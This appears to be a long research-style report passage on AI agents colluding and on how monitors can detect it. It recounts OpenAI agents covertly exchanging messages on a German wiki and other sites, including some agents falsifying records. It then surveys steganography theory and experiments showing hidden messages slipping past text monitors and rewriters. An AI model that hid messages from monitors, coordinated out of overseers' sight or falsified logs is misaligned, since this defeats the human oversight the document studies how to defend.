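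This is a reasonable inference from the timing, but the visits do not show who was looking or why, and the edits would also have stopped if the run had ended. The posts of early July show that some agents could still write. OpenAI has not said when it learned of the wiki. In a passage that Willison quotes, Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI officials had learned of it "weeks ago". The article is from early September, so that could mean August. The inference about June and the Reuters account could both be true if the staff who visited in June did not tell those officials, which would resemble what happened with the package server. If the inference about June is right, people at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages on a public site by 26 June, the day before the company's responders decided the ExploitGym run could continue.

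Stanciuc (2026) writes in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that the activity went undetected until late August. Outside researchers did not detect it until then, but the moderator had been deleting posts since early June.

Other questions cannot be answered from the wiki. Von Arx and colleagues had the agents' posts but not the reasoning the agents wrote before acting, which OpenAI keeps. They could not tell whether the task was part of training or testing, and they expect the reasoning would reveal much more about the agents' motives and strategy. The posts also do not show how so many agents came to choose the same obscure site. Willison raises the possibility that reinforcement learning taught the model about the wiki, so that later agents started out knowing where to look. The same explanation may apply to the second board on OpenAI's package server.

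### Further websites

Within a week, other investigators had found more sites. Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) cites six independent investigations that together identified more than ten. Nolan reports at least 12. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told Reuters of 18 sites that agents had used between May and July. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers on a chat server called Swarmchasers had traced likely activity to at least 14. These lists probably overlap, so their counts can't simply be added together.

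One of the sites was a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, which agents edited nearly 30 times and used to leave each other links. On some simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on Iowa cancer statistics.

Most of these finds came from searching for text. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published wiki data to an AI agent and had it look for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. It found new sites within hours. Other investigators matched identical strings of data or traced addresses to Azure. Searching for text worked well because the agents had reused their names and wording across sites.

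The evidence for the smaller sites is much weaker than for DSEWiki. Axios notes that most of the volunteers' finds are just a handful of posts, that much of the material lacks independent confirmation, and that nobody has traced most of the sites to a particular company. Reuters describes the behaviour as closer in some respects to spam than to hacking.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which could search its own sites' records, published an investigation on 5 October. It found attempted edits to Wikipedia that were never published, and edits meant to fetch data from other websites through a citation tool. Agents that the foundation thinks were probably OpenAI's had also left notes about their tasks on its public note-taking service, but this "did not appear to turn into coordination". The message board on OpenAI's package server began with similar notes.

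### OpenAI's response

OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident in a statement on X. According to SiliconANGLE, the company distinguished it from the Hugging Face attack, which had compromised the security of two companies and went through the usual process for security incidents. OpenAI regarded the wiki as another case of misalignment, in which a model departs from its developers' intentions, similar to cases it had already described in its research. CTech quotes the company as saying that the industry "does not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment of this kind. OpenAI also denied a claim in the Reuters story that its legal advisers had resisted a wider investigation.

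If a company files messages between agents under research findings, it may never notify the owners of the affected sites.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, but European law requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*). The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not give the date, which might have helped establish when the company knew about it.

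### Public pages and internal logs as evidence

Anyone can check the wiki's record, which is a large advantage over a company's logs. Von Arx and colleagues published their data for download, and Willison turned it into a searchable database the same day. OpenAI also did not choose which posts the researchers saw.

The record has gaps. DSEWiki saves only edits longer than 64 characters, and another site the agents used saves only those longer than 100, so a few deleted pages are lost. Short posts are the most likely to be missing, such as answers to statistics questions, which may be a single number. The published copy also omits personal information and almost all edits by people.

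Internal logs can link a message to the agent that wrote it and to that agent's reasoning, but outsiders can see those logs only if the company shares them. The period that OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues examine began four days after the wiki went quiet. Neither their final report nor OpenAI's own explicitly mentions the wiki. Readers of the two detailed reports would not have learned that the package server was one of several places where OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages.

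Matching the wiki's posts to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them would combine both kinds of record. Only OpenAI can do this, and it has not published such a comparison.

The known sites are also a biased sample. Investigators found them because agents had left readable text on pages that stayed online, often under names that appeared elsewhere. The same searches would miss messages on a site that keeps no history, behind a login, or in wording unlike that of the known posts. Yoon told Reuters it was "almost certain" that there was more to find. The openness of the known messages is also weak evidence of whether agents communicate covertly as well, since investigators who search for recognisable messages will find only those. Wikimedia's investigation is less biased because it began with a site's own records, but it covers only one organisation, which has a security team that most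 small websites lack. The logs of OpenAI's proxy would be a better sample because they would list every destination that the agents reached through it, whether or not anything readable remained there.

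## What steganography theory says a message reader can detect

OpenAI's agents left their notes in plain language, but agents could hide a conversation inside messages that look like ordinary work. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have studied how well a reader can detect such hidden communication, and most of their results apply to a monitor at a gateway.

### The warden and the gateway

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed the prisoners' problem. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them write to each other, but he reads every letter and will stop the plan if he finds any sign of a hidden message. The prisoners need letters that carry the plan but look innocent to him.

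With agents, the letters are messages and tool requests, and the warden is a monitor at a gateway that decrypts and reads them. False alarms are a much bigger problem for the monitor, because the warden has only two prisoners and good reason to suspect both, while a gateway may carry the traffic of thousands of agents, nearly all of them innocent.

A passive warden only reads the letters, while an active warden may also change them before delivery. American postal censors changed messages during the Second World War. One changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied asking whether father was dead or deceased. A gateway that logs and scores messages is a passive warden, and one that rewrites them is an active warden.

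### Cachin's bound

The passive warden has to decide between two explanations for what he reads, and Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated this as a statistical test. Ordinary messages follow a probability distribution C, which gives the frequency of every possible message. Messages with hidden content follow another distribution, S. The security of a hiding method is the relative entropy between the two, measured in bits:

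D(C‖S) = the sum, over all possible messages x, of C(x) · log₂(C(x) / S(x))

The logarithm compares a message's frequency in ordinary traffic with its frequency in traffic that carries hidden content, and the sum averages this comparison over ordinary traffic. The result is zero only if the two distributions are identical, in which case Cachin calls the method perfectly secure.

A detector reduces each message to one of two outputs, alarm or no alarm. Processing a message can never increase the relative entropy, so the outputs cannot separate the two kinds of traffic better than the messages themselves do. If f is the false-positive rate and r the recall, every detector must satisfy

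f · log₂(f / r) + (1 − f) · log₂((1 − f) / (1 − r)) ≤ D(C‖S)

The left side is zero when r equals f, meaning the monitor flags messages with hidden content as often as innocent ones. It grows as r rises above f, so a small D(C‖S) keeps recall close to the false-positive rate.

If a method has a relative entropy of 0.01 bits per message, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% cannot achieve a recall above about 2.7%. If the operator tolerates no false alarms, the limit falls to about 0.7%. If the 10 collusive messages among 100,000 in the earlier example used this method, a monitor with the 1% false-positive rate would catch at most about 0.27 of them on average and raise about 1,000 false alarms. A more capable monitor could not exceed these limits, because the inequality holds for every way of processing the message.

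### Evidence from many messages

Hidden content becomes easier to detect as the same pair of agents keeps writing. The relative entropies of independent messages add up, so 1,000 messages at 0.01 bits each come to 10 bits. The table below keeps the false-positive rate at 1%, but the monitor gives one verdict on the whole batch. The last column shows the best possible test in a simple case where the evidence from each message is small and normally distributed.

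| Messages in the batch | Total relative entropy | Upper limit on recall | Recall of the best test in the simple case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 bits | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 0.1 bits | 9.8% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 1 bit | 53% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 99.9% | 92% |

At 1,000 messages the bound no longer protects the sender. Cachin also shows that, for any fixed false-positive rate, the best test's chance of missing the hidden content eventually shrinks by a constant factor with each further message. D(C‖S) determines that factor.

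Cachin's definition for repeated messages divides the total divergence by the number of messages, so a method keeps the same security rating whether the sender uses it once or a thousand times. Song, Kong and You, in *The Study of Security in Steganography Based on K-L Divergence*, object that sample size greatly affects security and propose an amended measure. The total matters more to an operator because it determines whether the monitor can catch two agents that message each other often.

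The monitor benefits from the accumulation only if it keeps the messages and knows which ones belong together. If it stores a random 1% of the traffic, it has 10 of the 1,000 messages and the upper limit drops back to 9.8%. A login that many agents share dilutes the evidence similarly.

An experiment in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) shows evidence accumulating in practice. A small language model read invented incident records and wrote short messages telling a receiver which of 16 routes each incident should take. Each record also contained a private yes-or-no fact that was not needed for routing. The researchers altered the sender so that its messages revealed this fact to a receiver that could decode them. The receiver recovered the fact in all 8,192 test rounds, and routing accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 98.9% for the honest sender.

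A monitor built with knowledge of how the leak worked had an AUROC of 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on batches of 16. Monitors built without that knowledge, which looked for odd structure, characters or wording, stayed between 0.49 and 0.50. Cachin's bound describes the best possible detector, one given both C and S exactly. A real monitor rarely has S, so it may miss evidence that is present in the text.

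Messages in a conversation are also seldom independent, which can help the monitor. Pandey and colleagues give the example of two messages that each contain one random bit. The two bits match half the time if the sender is honest and every time if the sender is dishonest. Each message looks normal by itself in both cases, so a monitor that scores messages one at a time would miss the pattern, however accurate its scores.

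### Undetectable messages and their assumptions

Cryptographers, including Hopper and colleagues in 2002 and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues in 2023, have proved that under stated assumptions a sender can hide information in messages so well that a monitor that only reads the messages does essentially no better than guessing at detecting it. Collecting more messages does not help against a perfectly secure method, because none of them contains any statistical evidence of hiding. How much this should worry an operator depends on the assumptions.

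One assumption is that the sender knows what ordinary messages look like. A well-encrypted message resembles a string of random bits. Cachin notes that it would be perfectly secure under his definition if prisoners ordinarily exchanged random bits, but that no warden would let them. He calls the accuracy of the model for real data the crucial issue. If the sender misjudges what is ordinary, the relative entropy is small but positive, and evidence starts to accumulate again.

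The monitor faces the same difficulty. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that nobody can collect a reliable sample of C for the reasoning text of language models. They would first have to remove the texts with hidden content, which are the texts they need the sample to identify. Normal reasoning also varies considerably between models.

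An operator may be somewhat better off with messages between agents, since it can record what its agents send each other during harmless test jobs. But a new model or a new kind of job changes the distribution of normal messages, and agents that already hid something during the test jobs would contaminate the recording. The sender may well know more about this distribution than the monitor does, because it has the model that writes the messages.

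A second assumption is that the two parties agree on how to read the hidden content. In Cachin's model they share a secret key, exchanged out of the warden's sight, and the warden knows everything else about the method. Agents from two companies that have never been in contact may have had no chance to do this. Agents with a common memory or folder have more opportunities, and copies of one model may share habits from training. Many of OpenAI's agents ended up on the same obscure wiki without any known arrangement, although that is far from sharing a key. An operator should not rely on the lack of a key, because the leak in the routing experiment worked without one.

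The proofs also assume that the message arrives exactly as the sender wrote it. *StegoGuard-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) points out that a guarantee against detection does not ensure that the hidden content survives rewriting. Even if nothing alters the text, the sender and receiver may split it into tokens differently and lose the hidden message. A gateway that alters messages can therefore disrupt a channel it cannot detect, though tests of rewriting have had mixed results.

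The theoretical results are more encouraging for a stricter kind of alteration, in which the gateway forwards only entries from a fixed list. With 16 entries, a message can carry at most 4 bits of information, hidden or not. In the routing experiment, a gateway could replace each message with just the name of its route, and the receiver would make the same decisions. Pandey and colleagues prove that the forwarded messages could then reveal at most 0.028 bits about the private fact, compared with a full bit before. The proof covers every hiding method, including those that use a secret key, but it assumes that the fact is equally likely to be true or false on each route.

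The limit of 0.028 bits is twice the share of incidents that the sender routes wrongly, because once the right route is fixed, only a wrong answer can carry hidden information. This approach works when the receiver needs only a choice from a list, so a writing agent that needs a supplier report from a research agent could not use it.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues propose a test that does not require a sample of ordinary text. They reason that agents hide messages for a purpose, so the hidden content should help the receiver do something. Their measure, the steganographic gap, is how much more useful a message is to its intended receiver than to a trusted monitor.

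Suppose an operator suspects that one sales agent is secretly telling another which customers it will bid for. The auditor would proceed in four steps:

1. The auditor picks a task that the hidden content would help with and that has known right answers. Here the task is to predict which customers the first agent will bid for.
2. The second agent, called the Receiver, does the task without the first agent's messages and then with them. Say its accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, so the messages are worth 40 points to it.
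3. A trusted agent of similar ability that does not know the code, called the Sentinel, does the same. Say its accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, so the messages are worth 5 points to it.
4. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two gains, 35 points. Dividing it by the Receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 35/40, or about 0.88, which is the share of the useful information that only the Receiver could use.

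If U is the best score an agent can reach, the definition is

gap = (U of Receiver with message − U of Receiver without) − (U of Sentinel with message − U of Sentinel without)

Each agent's score without the messages has to come off first, because the Receiver might simply know more about the customers.

The gap can be positive even when D(C‖S) is zero, since it does not depend on how the text looks. The gap is zero when agents collude in plain language, such as by openly agreeing to divide up customers, because the Sentinel understands the messages as well as the Receiver does. It detects only concealment, so it cannot replace a monitor that reads openly written messages.

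### Experiments with the gap

Anwar and colleagues tested whether the measure behaves as it should on language models that hide their reasoning. They considered current models' ability to do this rudimentary, so they created the concealment themselves. In the main experiments, the same model wrote the reasoning and later used it, so it was both sender and Receiver. The results are therefore evidence about the measure, but they do not show how well it would work on traffic between agents.

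In the simplest experiment, a model worked through mathematics and logic problems, then used its own reasoning to answer them. The Sentinel received the same reasoning with some words enciphered. As the share of enciphered words increased from none to all, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. When the Sentinel was a weaker model, the gap was negative when few words were enciphered, because the weaker model needed the help more and gained more from it.

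A more realistic test used models trained to track a series of coin flips in codewords. One model used two codewords and another used four. The four-word model's reasoning improved its own accuracy by 52 points, but improved the accuracy of a Sentinel without codeword training by only about 4 points, a normalised gap of 0.92. A Sentinel trained on two of the four codewords gained 37 points, which reduced the gap to 0.29. The untrained Sentinel also lacked two codewords when it read the two-word model's reasoning, but the gap there was 0.70. The auditor therefore has to measure what a Sentinel can read rather than infer it from the number of codewords it lacks.

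In a third experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to write its reasoning in cipher while it planted a backdoor in a program. The audit task was to recover the secret input that activates the backdoor. The gap grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. It was smaller for Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5. The researchers suggest that a model from the same family may be able to partly decode the cipher, or that GPT-5's stricter safeguards hindered it. An operator might benefit from including a trusted copy of the suspect model among its Sentinels.

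The choice of task mattered as much as the choice of Sentinel. Anwar and colleagues enciphered the words of mathematical reasoning but left the numbers unchanged. When the task was to find the answer, the gap stayed near zero because the numbers were enough to find it. When the task was to tell whether the model had remarked that someone was testing it, the gap on the same kind of text rose sharply with the amount of cipher.

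The last main experiment checked for false alarms. The researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications in a warmer tone for one nationality than for another, without mentioning nationality. The summaries raised the accuracy of loan predictions to about 88%, but the untrained Sentinel reached the same accuracy because any capable reader can pick up the tone. With no positive gap, the summaries were not steganographic, although they were biased and an operator would want to know about them.

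### Using the gap on live traffic

According to Anwar and colleagues, the method works only if the auditor can intercept a message and replay it to both agents, observe their responses in a controlled setting where they can do no damage, and see the effect of the hidden content before the test ends.

A gateway can intercept messages, but it can replay them to the Receiver only if it can also run the Receiver, with the Receiver's memory and any secret shared with the sender. An operator that runs both agents can do this. Between companies it is usually impossible, because an agent reached through the A2A protocol does not expose its model or memory.

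The gap is also an average over many tasks, so it cannot show whether a single message hides information. Anwar and colleagues' standard set-up collected five pieces of reasoning per question and ten answers to each from both models, which makes 100 answers per question before the baseline runs. That is practical for one suspicious pair of agents but not for all of a gateway's traffic. The researchers suggest starting with statistical screening that takes little computation, then measuring the gap for the cases that need a closer look.

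A positive gap can arise without steganography. A Sentinel that is less capable than the Receiver, or unfamiliar with the message's style, will get less out of an honest message too. In a further test with six ways of marking loan summaries, the Sentinel's accuracy was 27 to 52 percentage points below the Receiver's. The largest gap was partly an artefact, because the Sentinel had learned from short lists and the marked summaries were long and hedged. When the Sentinel first restated each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which cut the gap to about 35 points. Repeating the test with several strong Sentinels makes such false alarms less likely.

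A gap of zero is even harder to interpret, because the Receiver may do badly on purpose if it suspects an audit. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is hard to do convincingly, since the Receiver would have to guess how well the Sentinel performs and match it. They also prove that for any finite list of audit tasks, some hidden content is useless for every task on the list but useful for another. Adding tasks can only shrink the set of messages that escape detection, never eliminate it. Hidden content may also be useless in the test but useful in deployment if it only makes sense together with a fact that the test leaves out.

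### Messages, actions and independent knowledge

Pandey and colleagues prove that if the receiver's response to each message is fixed and the monitor knows it, watching the receiver adds nothing to reading the messages. The monitor can already calculate how often each action will occur from how often each message arrives. Two senders with identical message frequencies therefore lead to identical action frequencies, even if only one of them leaks private information. This result seems to contradict the case for the gap, which is that actions can reveal what the text does not.

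The difference is that an auditor who measures the gap has the right answers to a task, and so has independent knowledge of the subject of the hidden content. The monitor in Pandey and colleagues' theorem lacks this knowledge. In their simplest example, two senders produce the same messages equally often and every incident goes to its correct route, but only one sender reveals the private fact. Even a monitor that knows the correct route of every incident cannot tell the senders apart.

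If the monitor also learns the private fact, it can identify the right sender 75% of the time from a single message. An honest sender's message matches the fact half the time by chance, so an honest sender would produce ten matches in a row only about once in a thousand runs.

An operator can get this kind of knowledge by keeping a trustworthy record of what each agent had read when it sent a message. The most likely places to collect the record are the model provider's interface and the agent's machine. An agent that controls the machine may falsify the record, however, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

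Such a record is not enough if the two agents share a secret key, because anyone without the key may see no connection between the messages and the private fact. The receiver's actions can then provide the missing evidence, since they will be related to the secret if the receiver decodes it and acts on it. Pandey and colleagues' theorem does not apply in this case, because it covers a receiver that responds only to the visible message. If a supplier's agent keeps bidding just under a buyer's confidential price limit, an investigator who knows the limit can see the pattern without decoding anything.

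*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes applying Cachin's test to everything an outside monitor can observe, including tool calls and timing as well as messages. Ghanem has not yet measured how well this works, but the theory supports the idea because the relative entropy of the full record is never smaller than that of the messages alone. Agents whose messages are perfectly ordinary may therefore still be detectable from their tool calls and timing.

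Agents could defeat this test too if their whole record matched that of honest agents. A bidding cartel would gain little from that, because its bids are part of the record and would have to look like those of real competitors. But an agent that leaks a medical diagnosis could still cause harm, because the recipient may use it months later, somewhere the monitor does not watch.

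## Experiments with monitors that read or rewrite messages

A gateway that rewrites messages can, in theory, disrupt hidden content it cannot detect. Rewriting also damages ordinary messages, so an operator would prefer to rewrite only the suspicious ones. Dimgba and Williams tested this arrangement with StegoGuard-LM, in which a detector selects texts for a language model to rewrite.

### Rewriting only what a detector flags

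Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, wrote 160 answers on everyday and technical topics. A program hid data in copies of the answers by three methods, A, B and C, and checked that an informed receiver could recover the data exactly. All three methods worked on 104 of the answers, which, each with three altered copies, make up the 416 matched texts of the main test. Method A hid roughly one bit per token, and method B hid only one to four bits per answer. Method C served as a control because a fixed clean-up rule removes its traces completely.

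The detector received the question and the answer, but not the original text or the hidden data. It calculated 17 numbers for each answer. Ten describe how predictable the text is to two other small language models, and five compare the two models' results. The last two measure whether the answer addresses the question and how closely it resembles a paraphrase of itself. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, combined the numbers into one score. In the main test, Dimgba and Williams used the detector only on topics absent from its training data. A separate scanner looked for method C.

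Dimgba and Williams used two thresholds. They set the strict one to target a false-positive rate of 1%, and the detector flagged 1 of the 104 clean answers. They set the sensitive one for the best balance between catching altered texts and avoiding false alarms, and the detector flagged 35 clean answers. Another small model, Gemma 2 2B, rewrote the flagged answers, with instructions to change the wording but keep the meaning, facts and useful detail. Unflagged answers went through unchanged. For comparison, they also rewrote every text, flagged or not.

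| Out of 104 texts in each row | Rewrite everything | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A: full recovery prevented | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Method B: full recovery prevented | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Method C: full recovery prevented (clean-up rule) | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Clean answers rewritten | 104 | 35 | 1 |

The rewriter was almost perfect against method B, but the strict detector sent it only one of the 104 altered texts, so a better rewriter could not have changed the result. The detector probably failed because one to four hidden bits leave very little statistical evidence in a single answer, as the theory of steganography would predict. A detector trained for method B alone did little better, with an AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.73 for the general detector.

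The detector's overall AUROC of 0.90 is the average of 0.99 for method A, 0.73 for method B and 1.00 for method C. An operator who knew only the overall figure might miss the failure on method B and expect decent protection against all three.

The sensitive setting's false positives are easier to defend because rewriting an innocent message is a milder mistake than investigating an innocent agent. Even so, if a gateway carried 100,000 messages and 10 of them used method B, this setting would rewrite about 34,000 innocent messages to stop about 7 of those 10.

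In a smaller follow-up with 48 of the answers, all of which the detector had already seen in training, a simulated sender could change methods after a failure. By the last round, the sender got 19 or 20 hidden bits through, compared with 10 for a sender that never changed methods. The gain came from six or seven of the answers and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Randomly varying the rewriter's wording gave no clear advantage.

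The senders in these tests chose from a fixed list, and the texts were single answers, not conversations. Dimgba and Williams did not test provably undetectable methods. The gateway would have to rewrite everything to counter those.

### What rewriting does to ordinary traffic

Much of what agents send each other cannot be reworded. Software has to match the names and arguments in a tool call exactly. If a rewriter changes one character of a task identifier, the task can't be found, and a similar change to a program may stop it working. A wrong figure in a price list is harder to notice because nothing fails. Any change to a digitally signed message invalidates the signature. A gateway could exempt code, figures, identifiers and signed data and rewrite only the surrounding prose, but then it would not protect against anything in the exempt parts.

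Even for prose, StegoGuard-LM gives only a rough measure of the damage from rewriting. In the follow-up, the system rewrote 16 of the 48 clean answers. The rewritten answers had an average similarity to the originals of 0.96, where 1 means identical. Dimgba and Williams caution that such a score cannot verify that facts are correct or that code works. The same model also did the rewriting and computed the score.

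A case study in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) tested whether agents could still finish their work when a model rewrote their messages. It used ChatDev, in which agents take the roles of a software company and write programs together. The agents attempted four small programs ten times each. Without rewriting, 15 of the 40 attempts succeeded fully, 13 failed, and the rest were partly successful. When a model rewrote every message without seeing its context, 4 succeeded and 20 failed. Showing the rewriter the context did not help, with 3 successes and 23 failures. Even with rewriting, the agents retained some capacity for hidden communication. The agents were weak by current standards, and a stronger team might cope better with badly worded messages.

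A stronger rewriter still makes factual errors. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite messages of 12 to 20 words about a simulated security incident. In 45 of 160 rewrites, the model changed logs described as available or awaiting review into logs under active review. A customer who reads that may decide there is no need to look at the logs. Only 28 of the 160 cases passed a stricter check, which required both the original and the rewrite to state the same facts and stay within the public report they summarised. This figure understates the rewriter's accuracy because some originals already went beyond the report.

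The messages came from a game for two agents. The sender knew which of four connections was malicious and had instructions to keep this confidential. The receiver chose one connection to block, and the pair scored if the receiver blocked the malicious one. After 60 rounds, pairs of Sol agents succeeded in 98.8% of the final tests, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody had given them a code or told them to communicate secretly.

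Rewriting the final messages cut the receiver's accuracy to 45%. In three further games, the rewriter was active from the first round, and the agents learned to communicate despite it. Their final accuracy was 75% to 88%, compared with 100% in matched games without rewriting. A test that introduces the rewriter only after the agents have settled on a way of communicating will therefore overstate how much protection rewriting provides.

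Anwar and colleagues trained a rewriter on their coin-flip task, rewarding it for shrinking the steganographic gap while preserving the receiver's performance. Destroying the hidden content would hurt that performance, so the reward should push the rewriter to put the content into words the monitor can understand. The trained rewriter reduced the gap. Making hidden content readable is a more attractive aim than scrambling messages, because legitimate content would survive too. But the training, like measuring the gap, requires access to the receiver.

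### One message, a memory or the whole transcript

A monitor that only reads messages avoids the damage caused by rewriting them. The simplest design judges each message separately, so it needs no storage and can block a message before delivery. A monitor with memory keeps notes from one message to the next. A retrospective monitor reads the whole transcript after the conversation ends, when it has the most evidence but can no longer prevent anything.

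The game with the malicious connection shows how a monitor can fail if it judges each message on its own. Dineen and colleagues had a Sol agent screen every message. The monitor saw the public report and the proposed message but not the earlier rounds, and it approved every final message that Sol senders wrote. It was not lenient with every sender, since only 10% of Claude Sonnet 5's final messages passed both the monitor and a preliminary format check.

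The monitor lacked the receiver's experience. When the researchers removed the receiver's memory of earlier rounds, the receiver's accuracy on the same messages fell to 26%, about the level of guessing. Restoring the last eight rounds raised it to 96%, so a modest memory might be enough for a monitor too. In a simpler version of the game, Dineen and colleagues gave a small program a record of the receiver's past successes, and it decoded 61% of the final messages, close to the receiver's 65%. They did not test a monitor with such a record, and a gateway might have trouble assembling one because it would need each round's outcome as well as the agents' messages.

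Giving monitors more text does not reliably help them catch covert exchanges. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) ran all three designs on the same group conversations. In the condition without signalling guidance, the monitors, including those that read complete transcripts, caught 17% to 45% of successful covert exchanges at a 5% false-positive rate.

Retrospective monitors can also look better than they are. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between two options. In 1,000 of the discussions, some members had secret instructions to push the option that the evidence did not support. Two language model judges read the public discussion. Both had an AUROC of 0.97 when the votes were included, but 0.67 when they read only the discussion before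 the vote.

The high scores are partly circular because, in the tests after the vote, an attempt counted as successful collusion only if every colluder had voted for the unsupported option. A rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for that option reached an AUROC of 0.99 without using the discussion. An operator could sometimes use the outcome in the same way, but only if it already knew the right decision and so had little need for the committee.

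The scores from before the vote are more informative, particularly because Mohsin and Rahman chose difficult innocent cases. In some of the 1,900 innocent discussions, agents coordinated honestly in private, openly stated a preference, or received the secret instructions and refused to follow them.

| Text monitor, before the vote | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 20% | 0.68 |
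| ModernBERT, a small language model trained for the task | 18% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B as judge | 10% | 0.67 |
| Mistral-Small-24B as judge | 25% | 0.67 |

Even the best of these monitors would give an operator many false alarms. If one committee in a hundred were colluding, about four in five of the Mistral judge's alarms would be false, and it would miss three quarters of the colluding committees. Larger models might do better, and Mohsin and Rahman did not test the largest commercial ones as judges. But a monitor that reads only public messages cannot detect what colluders never say in them, and many colluders did not argue for their option before the vote.

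### Access to the private channel

The colluders in the committees planned in a private channel that the monitors could not read. A gateway that carries all the agents' traffic would give monitors access to both channels. Text monitors performed best in a test with that kind of access.

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents divide up software tasks. Two members of each team had a private channel and instructions to maximise their joint reward. The researchers measured the pair's advantage by comparing how much reward its members and the other agents each lost through poor task choices. The advantage averaged 3.8 points in 40 runs without a monitor and 0.4 in 40 matched runs where a monitor read the private channel and reported any pact to the whole team. The monitor used the same small model as the agents, GPT-5.4 Mini.

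The monitor had an easier job than the judges in the committee experiment because it only had to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, whether or not the agreement harmed anyone. The experiment shows that exposing private deals can remove most of their benefit, but not that the monitor could distinguish a harmful deal from ordinary teamwork. In a company where agents are supposed to split up work among themselves, the same rule would flag them constantly.

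Nakamura and colleagues also compared a language-model judge with human annotators. Three annotators and GPT-5.4 rated 36 transcripts for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. On whether collusion had occurred, the judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the consensus of two annotators, compared with 0.67 for the third annotator's ranking. On whether agents had tried to tamper with others' decisions, the correlations were 0.42 for the judge and 0.66 for the annotator. With so few transcripts, neither difference was statistically significant. The annotators also disagreed with each other a good deal, so a better judge would not settle every case. A smaller judge model, GPT-5.4 Nano, gave lower scores and found less collusion.

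### Collusion without instructions

In most of these experiments, agents colluded because the researchers had told them to. This guarantees enough cases to measure recall and lets the researchers know which conversations involve collusion. But the prompt then determines much of how the agents behave, including how hard they try to hide. Mohsin and Rahman's colluders were told to steer the committee without anyone noticing. One person wrote all the scenarios and instructions, and relatively small models played the agents. A recall of 25% in that setting is weak evidence of the recall for agents that begin to collude by themselves, which could be higher or lower.

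Some evidence suggests that it could be higher. Mohsin and Rahman also tested a word-count classifier on conversations that Shi and colleagues had published in 2026, in which agents had started to collude without instructions. It reached an AUROC of 0.89 because these agents discussed their collusion openly in the channel. OpenAI's agents were similarly open on the package server and the wiki. But in the game with the malicious connection, the agents' messages passed the monitor, even though they had no instructions to collude and had orders to protect the secret.

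When agents aren't instructed to collude, it is also less clear what a monitor should flag. Nakamura and colleagues gave pairs of agents a private channel and only their ordinary instructions, and repeated this with 19 models. On average, the judge's collusion score rose by half a point on the five-point scale, but the pairs gained no detectable advantage over their teammates. In one private message, an agent claimed a poster task that suited its skills and suggested that its partner take another to avoid duplicates. A strict text monitor would flag messages like this even though the agents were doing their job.

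The DSEWiki posts could be used for a more realistic test, since frontier models wrote them without any researcher staging the exchange. The published copy leaves out almost all the edits by people, so measuring a false-positive rate would require comparable innocent messages from elsewhere, preferably from agents working on the same kind of task.

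## Experiments with behavioural signals and model activations

Text monitors miss collusion that never appears in the messages they read, but it may leave evidence in the agents' actions, such as their votes, bids, contacts and the timing of their requests. It may also leave evidence in the activations of the models that run the agents, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

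An operator can often record agents' actions at a gateway, because bids, tool calls and file requests usually pass through it. OpenAI's automatic alerts in 2026 relied on this kind of evidence. Activations normally stay on the computers that run the model, so only the model's provider, or a company that runs an open model itself, can record them.

### Measuring what a group's actions cost

One way to look for collusion in actions is to compare the outcome with what honest agents would have achieved. Nakamura and colleagues turn this into a formula. A group of two or more agents colludes by at least Δ if

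F(x\*) − F(x_S, x̄_rest) ≥ Δ

F is the score the operator wants the whole system to maximise. x\* is the solution the system reaches in normal operation, x_S is the suspected group's actual choices, and x̄_rest is a fixed baseline for everyone else's choices. Suppose agents that arrange hospital transfers normally score 90 points, and the score falls to 78 when two suspects' actual choices replace their usual ones. The loss is 12 points, which counts as collusion if Δ is 10. Because the other agents' choices stay fixed, their mistakes don't count against the suspects.

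The operator can use the formula only if it can write its goal as a score, has a record of normal operation, and already knows whom to suspect. The formula also cannot distinguish collusion from incompetence, because two agents that misunderstood the task could cause the same loss.

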